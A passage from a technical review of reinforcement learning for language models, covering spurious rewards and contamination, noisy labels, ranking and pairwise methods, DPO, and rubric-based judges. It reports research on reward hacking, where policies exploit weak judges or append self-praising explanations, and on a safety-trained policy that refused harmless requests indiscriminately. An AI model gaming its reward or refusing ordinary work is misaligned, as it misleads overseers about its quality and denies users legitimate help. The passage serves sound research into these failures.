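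Their experiments with other models are stronger evidence, and show that the gains are not unique to the model in which they were first found. With random rewards and no clipping, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps. Its gradients exploded at around step 150 and its score collapsed, but a run with clipping also improved. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B didn't improve as much, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score fluctuated when it was trained on harder contest problems.

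Training settings also matter. Chen, Li and colleagues report that Oertell and colleagues (2025) found no consistent benefit from random rewards but used a learning rate one-fifth as large, half the batch size, different problems and a limit of 1,024 tokens per response.

### Did the model already know the answers?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen's training data contained the benchmark. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often the models reproduced the rest word for word.

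| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, many of which could not be solved from the visible text. On LiveMathBench, which was released after the model, the figure was 2.0%.

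The gains from spurious rewards were also smaller on newer problems. In experiments by Shao, Li and colleagues, random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the models' release, gains from all the incorrect or random rewards ranged from −0.4 to 4.5 points. Each set has only 30 problems, so differences of a couple of points mean little.

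Wu and colleagues tested rewards without contamination by generating random arithmetic problems with five or ten steps, using 700 for training and 300 for validation. Correct rewards, which gave partial credit for close answers, steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B until it beat the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and the gains faded on ten-step problems. Rewarding wrong answers and penalising right ones quickly ruined the model's performance.

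This result rules out the idea that a model good at mathematics will improve with any reward. But long sums differ from contest problems in other ways too, and the model may have no useful behavior to strengthen on them. Recall also doesn't fully explain the results on MATH-500, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B keeps its accuracy when the numbers in familiar problems change.

Contamination and clipping are compatible explanations. Wu and colleagues suggest that clipping favours memorised answers because they have a high probability. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the recall of memorised answers to particular layers of the network. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, so it assumes the contamination it needs to test for.

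A simpler factor is the unusually low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template sharply reduces the untrained model's accuracy, and that much of the apparent gain only recovers what the model could do without the template. Shao, Li and colleagues raised the untrained model's score from 49.4% to 68.8% by putting a paragraph of meaningless placeholder Latin before each problem, which is close to the 70.8% it reached with random rewards. If so many changes can bring out the same ability, random changes to the weights may sometimes do so too, whether or not clipping contributes.

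### What do truly wrong labels cost?

Models also improved on labels treated as wrong partly because some of those labels were right. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, inspected 20 of these labels from the work of Shao, Li and colleagues and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the answer key listed only one. In other cases, the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent expression.

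Zhu and Kang then rechecked the whole dataset. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem, and a symbolic checker compared the supposedly wrong label with that list. GPT-5 then looked for matches the checker had missed. The researchers reviewed samples of 100 by hand, improved GPT-5's instructions when they found mistakes, and repeated this until a new sample contained none. A clean sample of 100 implies an error rate below about 3%, with 95% confidence.

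This process removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 problems. Some correct labels may remain, because if 16.4% of the original labels were correct, the chance of finding at least eight correct ones in a random sample of 20 would be about 1 in 100.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the remaining wrong labels scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC than the same model trained on correct ones. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. In runs that varied the share of wrong labels, every share tested lowered the average score, and the drop grew steadily from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

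The damage was greater when the model had several attempts at each problem. Training on wrong labels improved its first attempt compared with the untrained model, but with more attempts its score was up to 6.1 points lower. Its responses on AIME were also shorter, averaging 932 tokens compared with 1,343 when trained on correct labels.

Zhu and Kang argue that training on wrong labels worked in the earlier experiment mainly because some of those labels were actually correct. Their figures support a smaller role for the correct labels. The gap between correct and wrong labels on MATH-500 was 5.0 points in the original experiment and 9.0 after the clean-up, so the hidden correct labels might account for about four points of a 24-point gain. This comparison is rough because Zhu and Kang used a learning rate ten times higher. Mislabelling also can't explain the gain from random rewards, which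 use no labels.

An answer key that is always wrong rejects every correct response, so its Youden index is negative and the theory of random errors predicts collapse. The model improved instead, probably because the formatting and partly sound reasoning in the rewarded responses carry over to other problems, while the specific wrong answers do not. Shao, Li and colleagues give a similar explanation.

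Random labels did much more harm. When Zhu and Kang replaced the answers with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, the model scored 6.7 to 27.8 points lower after training than before. Sound reasoning almost never leads to such a label, so the few rewards the model received may have taught it to guess.

Zhu and Kang tried five alternatives to plain GRPO on data with half of the labels wrong, including Dr. GRPO, DAPO and the forward correction described earlier. None was consistently better than GRPO, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on correct labels. They gave the forward correction the true error rates, but it isn't designed for a wrong answer key, which favours one particular wrong answer.

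### Can reward accuracy be unimportant?

These results weaken any claim based on Qwen2.5 models and MATH-500 that reward accuracy hardly matters. In the first table, random rewards produced 21.4 of the 29.1 points gained with correct labels, so only the other 7.7 points depended on the information in the rewards. Wrong labels kept 2.7 of those points, or 35%. The usual comparison, with the untrained model, gives 83% because it also counts the gain from random rewards.

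The same caution applies to the earlier finding that a Qwen2.5-7B model kept 95% of its improvement on MATH-500 when 40% of verdicts were flipped. Wu and colleagues found that this model could complete 21.2% of the benchmark's problems word for word. But random rewards don't explain its gain, because Gupta and Joshi report that it learned nothing when half of the verdicts were flipped.

The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and using runs with random or otherwise meaningless rewards as controls. Benchmarks written after the model's release would also address contamination. Gupta and Joshi explain why some studies found that training tolerates reward errors while others found harm by distinguishing random errors from errors tied to particular problems, such as a wrong answer key.

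Wrong answer keys are common in some real datasets. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a collection of questions to translate into database queries, and found errors in 372 (62%). They corrected the errors by hand and trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on both the original and corrected examples. On a separately corrected test set, the models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

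## Can the algorithm be changed to rely less on reward scores?

Repairing labels, verifiers and reward models takes separate work for every dataset. Several research groups have instead changed the training algorithm to use less of the information in reward scores. Scores for a group of responses show both how the responses rank and how far apart they are. Some methods use only the ranking. Others have a judge compare responses directly, or train on preference pairs without a reward model.

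### Keeping only the order

Choi and colleagues argue that reward models learn from comparisons, so their rankings deserve more trust than the sizes of their gaps. Their algorithm, Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (GOPO), ranks the $G$ responses in a group from 1 (highest score) to $G$ (lowest). It then replaces GRPO's standardised advantage with

$$A_i = 2 - \frac{4\,(\text{rank}_i - 1)}{G-1}$$

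The best response gets 2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them. The four answers to 17 × 24 that a reward model scored earlier show the difference:

| Answer | Reward model's score | GRPO advantage | GOPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408 (correct) | 2.1 | +1.00 | +2.00 |
| 418 | 1.6 | +0.44 | +0.67 |
| 398 | 1.4 | +0.22 | −0.67 |
| 308 | −0.3 | −1.66 | −2.00 |

The answer 308 has a very low score, which pulls down the group's mean, so GRPO reinforces the wrong answer 398. GOPO ignores how low that score is and penalises 398. However, it still reinforces the wrong answer 418 because 418 ranks second.

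Distorting the reward scores cannot affect GOPO if their order stays the same. GRPO cancels a uniform change of scale, but GOPO also removes the effect of outliers and uneven gaps between scores. Raising the scores to the 8th power, which made GRPO collapse in an experiment described earlier, would leave GOPO's advantages unchanged.

However, the gaps between scores also indicate which parts of a ranking are reliable, because the order of near-ties is almost random. Choi and colleagues deliberately amplify small differences because they assume the order is reliable. GOPO therefore gives near-ties full-sized updates, as GRPO does, whereas Dr. GRPO keeps those updates small. Exact ties are a bigger problem for GOPO. If eight responses all pass a verifier, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, but a strict ranking must place some above others arbitrarily.

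Choi and colleagues compared GOPO with GRPO on Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using eight responses per prompt. A Skywork reward model built on Qwen3-8B supplied the scores in all but one of the settings. GPT-5 then compared the two policies' responses after equal numbers of training steps. GOPO's win rate ranged from 46% to 62% across checkpoints and sampling temperatures, and was usually above 50%. At the final checkpoint, the averages over three temperatures were:

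| Policy | Summaries (TL;DR) | Conversation (UltraChat) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 56% | 52% |
| Qwen3-4B | 51% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56% | 57% |

On IFEval, where a program can check whether responses follow the instructions, GOPO also reached higher scores at earlier checkpoints.

The main benefit may be speed. GOPO matched GRPO's best validation reward in roughly half as many steps, but at that point its responses won only 50% to 53% of comparisons with those of the final GRPO policy. Part of the speed may come from larger updates. The average squared advantage is 1 in GRPO and $4(G+1)/(3(G-1))$ in GOPO, or 1.71 for a group of eight. Larger advantages also weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward, and GOPO's policies did move away from the reference model faster. Running GRPO with a higher learning rate or a smaller $\beta$ would help show how much of the gain comes from the ranking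 itself.

### Comparing responses directly

Ranking the scores doesn't help much if the scores are mostly noise. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language-model judge score the same responses several times. In the example they show, a response's score varied between attempts about as much as scores varied across the group. They argue that this gets worse during training, because the responses become more alike and their scores fall within a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9. They instead show the judge two responses at once and ask which is better.

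*Writing-Zero* applies this idea to creative writing with an algorithm called Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO). For each prompt, BRPO picks one response from the group at random as a reference, and a judge compares every response with it. A response that the judge prefers to the reference gets an advantage of +1, and any other gets −1.

If the judge's preferences form a consistent ranking, a response's average advantage over all possible references falls by the same amount with each step down the ranking. BRPO is then a noisier version of GOPO, with advantages spanning about half the range. In a single update, however, an excellent response and one that barely beats the reference both get +1, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues criticise as too coarse. BRPO also skips prompts with very one-sided results, which in a group of 16 means that at least 13 responses get the same reward.

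Qwen3-32B-Base scored 3.84 on an in-house writing test after training with BRPO and 2.83 after GRPO with an ordinary reward model, even though BRPO's judge was less accurate than the reward model. The judge picked the preferred text in 57.5% of creative-writing pairs, and the reward model did so in 64.7%. The policy trained with the reward model learned to append explanations of how well it had done the task, and these were about seven times as long as the BRPO policy's.

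The experiment changed both the judge and the algorithm, so it can't show which one helped. The test scores also came from another reward model trained by the same team. When both methods started from a fine-tuned model, their scores were closer, at 3.93 against 3.69. In a human evaluation of 166 cases, the BRPO policy did better in 28 and worse in 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

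Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Tournament-GRPO*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write research reports with GRPO-type methods, using the same judge but varying how they turned its verdicts into rewards. In their tournaments, the judge picks winners from small sets of responses, and the winners earn points and advance to the next round. Before this training, the model scored 32.1 on the test.

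| Reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score per response | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| Scores on several criteria, combined | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| Scores on several criteria, each normalised separately | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Share of comparisons won within the group | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Tournament, average of ten settings | 47.1 | 51.8 |

Training on a single overall score lost all its gains in the second epoch, while training on comparisons kept improving the policy. But training on separately normalised criteria, which involves no comparisons, also kept improving it. The best tournament setting reached 55.1, but this figure is inflated because it was selected as the highest of ten test scores. The judge used in training also graded the test.

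Comparing every pair of responses takes more computation than scoring each response once. A group of 16 needs 120 comparisons. Zhang, Chen and colleagues reduce this to 30 by first comparing 15 responses with a reference response, then using the results to seed a knockout tournament. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) splits the group into random pairs, which takes eight comparisons. Both methods show the judge each pair in both orders, because judges can favour a response for its position. In the *Writing-Zero* project, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the first response the higher score about 60% of the time.

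Direct comparison removes the need for a judge to score responses on a consistent scale. It doesn't correct the judge's biases, so if the judge prefers longer answers, they still win more comparisons. Near-ties also remain a problem, because two equally good responses still produce a winner and a loser unless the method allows a draw.

### Preferences that no single score can represent

Preferences can be circular. Raters might prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity, and C to A for its brevity. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, because A would have to score higher than itself. If the three preferences are equally strong, Bradley–Terry training gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Rewards based on win rates handle this case sensibly. Each response wins once and loses once, so all the advantages are zero. A knockout tournament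 would instead pick a winner based on which two responses were compared first.

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, train with a preference model that can represent such circles. It represents each response as arrows in $k$ separate planes. If response $i$ has the arrow $(u_i, w_i)$ in a plane, its score against response $j$ there is

$$s(i,j) = w_i u_j - u_i w_j$$

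With a single plane, every arrow has length 1, and the score is the sine of the angle between two arrows. Three responses whose arrows are 120 degrees apart form a cycle in which each scores 0.87 against the next, a predicted preference of 70%.

In each plane, their algorithm, GPRL, averages a response's scores against the rest of the group. It standardises these averages separately for each plane and adds them. If a response gets +2 in a plane that tracks length and −1 in each of two others, its total is zero, so it gains no advantage from extra length. If GPRL added the raw scores instead, and length scores varied ten times as much as the others, length would decide the result.

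Umer and colleagues prove that if a response gains in one plane and loses in the others, its total falls when the weighted losses exceed the weighted gain. This is true of any weighted sum, including one used as an ordinary reward, so the protection depends on the separate standardisation and on whether the planes capture the right qualities.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three epochs with reward models of 8 billion parameters. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

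| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO with a Bradley–Terry reward model | 41.92% |
| GPRL, one plane | 44.21% |
| GPRL, two planes | 51.86% |
| GPRL, three planes | 56.51% |
| GPRL, six planes | 55.74% |
| GPRL, three planes standardised together | 52.34% |

GPRL with three planes beat GRPO by 14.59 points and gave shorter responses. A single plane can represent circular preferences, but it added only about two points. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from separating several qualities, as in the research-report experiment, rather than from representing circular preferences.

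The comparison somewhat favours GPRL, because the GRPO run had peaked before the third epoch. GPRL also has a controller that gives less weight to any plane whose share of the variance grows too much. By the fifth epoch, the win rate was 56.47% with the controller and 47.82% without it. But after the second epoch, the run without the controller was two points ahead, when the measured drift was far below the level that activates the controller. Differences of about two points may therefore be variation between runs.

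GPRL also inherits the preference model's mistakes. Umer and colleagues acknowledge that it can't recover a quality the preference model has missed, and that standardising each plane amplifies existing biases. They suggest that the six-plane version did slightly worse because the extra planes picked up noise.

### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs as if it were a reward model. It starts from the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, given earlier, and solves it for the reward:

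$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss, with the policy under training in place of $\pi^*$, gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

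Training lowers this loss by making the chosen response $y_c$ more likely relative to the rejected one $y_r$. This requires no sampling, critic or separate reward model. Related methods include SimPO, which drops DPO's reference model and uses the average log-probability per token, and KTO, which trains on individual responses labelled good or bad.

DPO removes the reward model but keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption. It gives each response a single implicit score, so it can't represent circular preferences. The size of the gaps between scores still matters, and if raters always prefer one response to another, no finite gap is large enough. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the implicit rewards can grow towards infinity, sometimes leaving even the preferred responses with almost no probability. DPO also trains the policy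 directly on the preference labels, including any that are wrong.

The result also depends on the reference model. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected response 163,000 times as likely as the chosen one. At $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that fits a 73% preference exactly multiplies the odds of the chosen response by about 22,000, so the rejected one is still about seven times as likely. Yang, Zhang and colleagues describe this as a failure of DPO's equivalence to RLHF, and they propose requiring the policy to make the chosen response more likely than the rejected one. But PPO with the same reward and $\beta$ would have the same optimal policy, as they acknowledge for RLHF in general, so the problem comes from the KL penalty and the reference model.

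### What fresh samples add

DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, so it gets no feedback on the new responses its policy learns to write. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* tests how much this matters. The paper proves that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policies under idealised conditions, including exact optimisation and a reward model that can represent the same reward functions as the policy.

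The experiments gave a different result. The researchers trained Pythia models to summarise posts, using the same preference data and the DPO loss throughout. For the online version, they also trained a reward model on that data. They sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy as it was before this stage, ranked them with the reward model, and used the best and worst as a new pair. GPT-4o compared the trained models' summaries with human ones.

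| Training | Win rate, 1.4B | Win rate, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the fixed pairs | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Online DPO from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO beat ordinary DPO by about six points after the same number of gradient steps. A second pass over the fixed pairs raised the smaller model only to 52.2%. The paper's preferred explanation is that recognising a good summary is easier than writing one, so a reward model can learn more from the same comparisons than a policy can.

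The policy received only the reward model's ranking, not its scores. Fresh samples can therefore help even when the gaps between scores aren't calibrated, but something has to rank them. Online DPO reintroduces the reward model, which may rank the current policy's responses wrongly. Ordinary DPO avoids that risk, but researchers have observed over-optimisation in DPO runs too.

### Attempts to join the two families

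*Proximal Preference Optimization*, by Liu, Jiang and colleagues, adds PPO's clip to DPO. Let $h$ be the implicit reward of a response, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and let $\rho$ be the ratio of its current probability to its probability at the start of the batch. DPO uses the difference $h_c - h_r$ between the chosen and rejected responses. The new method, P²O, instead calculates

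$$\min\big(\rho_c h_c - \rho_r h_r,\;\; \text{clip}(\rho_c)\,h_c - \text{clip}(\rho_r)\,h_r\big)$$

where the clip keeps each ratio between 0.85 and 1.15. In PPO, the ratio corrects for changes in the policy since it wrote the responses. P²O takes its responses from a fixed dataset, so here the ratio only limits how far the policy moves. This may make it safer to reuse the same pairs, but it doesn't correct wrong preferences or supply fresh samples.

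The evidence for P²O is thin. Liu, Jiang and colleagues used 400 training pairs and 100 test pairs from each of three datasets, and models of at most 1 billion parameters. They measured whether the implicit reward ranked the test pairs correctly, not whether the policy wrote better responses. P²O beat DPO in six of nine comparisons, but by at most eight percentage points. An accuracy measured on 100 pairs has a standard error of about five points. The largest difference favored DPO, which scored 77% to P²O's 63% on the Orca dataset with a 355-million-parameter model.

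*f-GRPO and Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) combines fresh samples with preference pairs. Its f-GRPO method treats above-average responses in a group as good examples and below-average ones as bad, then trains the policy to separate them using one of six measures of divergence. The weights in its loss contain the exponential of the reward, so f-GRPO remains sensitive to outliers and to the scale of the rewards. A hybrid version, f-HAL, averages this loss with a similar one on fixed preference pairs.

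They tested the methods on safety training, using a learned reward model and Qwen2.5 models. The scores below combine resistance to harmful requests with general ability, and the last three rows are averages over the six divergences:

| Method | 7B | 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the reward model | 38.2 | 16.8 |
| DPO on preference pairs | 42.7 | 30.3 |
| f-GRPO with the reward model | 45.1 | 30.0 |
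| Similar loss on preference pairs only | 58.3 | 48.4 |
| Hybrid (f-HAL) | 59.9 | 47.2 |

The 1.5-billion-parameter GRPO policy had learned to refuse indiscriminately, even when asked how recycling could reduce a carbon footprint. The hybrid answered that question and still refused to generate fake credit card numbers. But training on preference pairs alone did almost as well as the hybrid on the larger model and slightly better on the smaller one, so the reward model contributed little. The pairs may have been better suited to the task, because they came from a dataset about when to comply and when to refuse, whereas the reward model had been trained on more general preferences.

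Haldar and colleagues prove that the hybrid improves the average reward if the reward model and the preference data rank responses consistently. This condition fails when the reward model gives its highest scores to refusals of harmless requests.

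## Do rubrics and model judges make a dependable reward for open-ended tasks?

Changing the algorithm can't supply information that the reward lacks. No program can check medical advice, a scientific explanation or a story, and if developers ask a model judge for one overall score, they give it no guidance on which qualities count. A rubric lists weighted criteria written for a particular prompt, so the judge only has to decide whether the response meets each one. Developers hope that many small checks will be almost as reliable as an answer key.

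### How a rubric becomes a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compute the reward as the weighted share of criteria that a response meets:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, c_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $c_k$ is the judge's verdict on criterion $k$, either 1 or 0, and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. An answer key is the special case with one criterion that a program checks.

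One of their medical prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis over the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150 at first, because rapid correction is risky. Suppose a response recommends the full 780:

| Criterion (shortened) | Type | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
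| Recommends about 150 in the first four hours | Essential | 1.0 | No |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | Important | 0.7 | No |
| Shows the steps to 780, then notes the lower dose | Important | 0.7 | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | Important | 0.7 | Yes |
| Mentions that the acidosis calls for caution | Optional | 0.3 | No |
| Doesn't leave out the risk of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 | No |

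The reward is 1.7/5.3 = 0.32. If the judge overlooks the second half of the fourth criterion, this judge error raises the reward to 0.45. A different response that meets all seven criteria gets a reward of 1 even if it also makes a false claim about another drug. This is a rubric error that even a perfect judge would not fix, because no criterion covers that claim.

### What rubrics add

Gunjal and colleagues had language models write the rubrics, usually from reference answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the most successful version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one score from 1 to 10, without a fixed formula. They tested the policies on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. One comparison used 3,500 of its prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing:

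| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The reference answer and the rubric each added about eight points alone, and together they added twelve. Much of the benefit therefore comes from having a trusted answer rather than from the list format. Gunjal and colleagues call even the weakest rubric reward significantly better than scoring against a reference answer, but the difference in the table is 0.3 points.

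HealthBench also grades with rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so the policies may partly have learned to score well with this kind of judge. GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, largely avoids this problem. Rubric rewards beat rewards based on overall scores by up to 7% in relative terms on GPQA-Diamond, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

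Rubrics can also supplement a verifier. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), some researchers use them in mathematics to penalise faulty reasoning that a check of the final answer would miss.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to everyday instructions. The researchers took 130,000 instructions from real conversations and had small models respond to them. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model then wrote yes-or-no questions about the ways a response could fail. To score the policy's responses, the same model rated them from 0 to 100 on each question, and the ratings were averaged over 25 attempts. Where a program could answer a question, such as whether a required word was present, its result also counted toward the score.

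They used the scores to choose the better of two responses and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the pairs with DPO. Other runs took their preferences from two reward models, or from the same judge without a checklist:

| Source of preferences | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model, 27B | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
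| ArmoRM reward model, 8B | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Judge without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Judge with a checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The last two rows are the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the checklist, which improved all four scores by 3.6 to 8.0 points. On IFEval, the checklist raised the average score from 77.3 to 78.6, while every other source of preferences lowered it.

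The checklist judge was nevertheless worse than the reward models on most of RewardBench. It chose the better response in 88.5% of reasoning pairs and 71.4% of safety pairs, compared with 98.1% and 93.0% for Skywork and 97.3% and 90.5% for ArmoRM. Higher benchmark accuracy again did not predict a better trained policy. But the best reward for training depended on the task. Checklists did best on InFoBench and FollowBench, which test whether a response satisfies each part of an instruction, while Skywork did best on the two benchmarks of general requests.

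The experiment also gave the policy little chance to exploit the judge, because DPO learned from pairs that the judge had scored before training. Even so, models in early runs sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response, so Viswanathan and colleagues added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly. PPO and GRPO keep sampling new responses during training, so they can find such gaps in a checklist more easily than DPO can.

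### When the judge is wrong

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this with GRPO in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A reference panel of three larger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses against the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

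Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92.1% of both. Most of the weak judge's mistakes were false positives, which made up 10.3% of its medical verdicts and 19.8% of its science verdicts.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

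| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept climbing while the panel's scores levelled off. Part of the rise in false credit in the table could occur without the policy finding a new exploit, because once a policy stops improving, most newly credited criteria will be credited by mistake. On HealthBench, which gives more independent evidence, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same growth in false credit with the weak judge, though each setting had only one run.

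The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. The judge credited a criterion when the response met only part of it, inferred a statement that the response never made, or accepted a statement on the same topic in place of the exact point required. The strong judge made about one-seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions. A policy can learn to cause all three kinds of mistake by mentioning the right topics without giving specifics.

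Some judge errors are hard for a policy to find. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added known biases to a rubric judge. Gupta and Joshi report that policies exploited six of the eight biases, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. Biases less related to the task took longer to exploit.

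Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning signal that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample responses, and measure how much less likely the policy would be to write the same responses without it. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy rubrics without being shown them. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it did not provide this warning.

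### When the rubric leaves things out

A better judge solved only part of the problem. After medical training with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the trained policy's responses with those of the original model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when judging without them.

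The panel also rated separate qualities on a seven-point scale. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The responses had become longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight was on criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Less than 9% was on avoiding faults or checking that statements were true. It is easy to list what a good answer should include, but impossible to list every way it might mislead. An extra sentence may satisfy another criterion and rarely lowers the score, so the response that covers more tends to get the higher advantage within a GRPO group.

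Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this evidence is correlational, because they didn't train with rebalanced rubrics. The panel's judgements without a rubric may also be biased. But a stronger judge roughly halved the fall in overall quality on medical questions and reduced it even more on science questions.

This result also limits what other rubric experiments can show. About 76% of HealthBench's weight is on the same kind of criteria, so a policy can score higher on it while its answers get worse in ways the benchmark hardly measures. The warning signal described above has the same limitation, because it measures only how well the policy has absorbed the rubrics.

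Adding negative criteria in advance may not be enough. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria from their model-written rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that a language model struggles to predict which mistakes a policy will make. Baldo and colleagues avoid predicting them by adding penalties during training. They also cite a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating responses with a shared rubric, so even expert criteria leave room for interpretation.

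Two newer methods modify the rubric itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects before training, while *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at every training step. If the criteria have equal weights and the number left out is fixed, the average reward over all selections equals the full rubric's reward. Dropout may make the reward for a narrow exploit less consistent, but it can't penalise a fault that no criterion covers.

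### Does reasoning make a judge safer?

A judge that reasons before giving its verdict might catch more of these errors. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, with a design like the one Gao and colleagues used for reward models. Their "gold" judge was gpt-oss-120b, which Mahmoud and colleagues used as their strong judge. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of these models gave a score directly, while others first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and then trained with GRPO to match its scores.

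The smaller judges then supplied the rewards for training three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold judge on fixed responses, where 100 is perfect, and what happened to the gold judge's scores for the policies:

| Judge used in training | Agreement | Gold judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
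| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, no imitation stage | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

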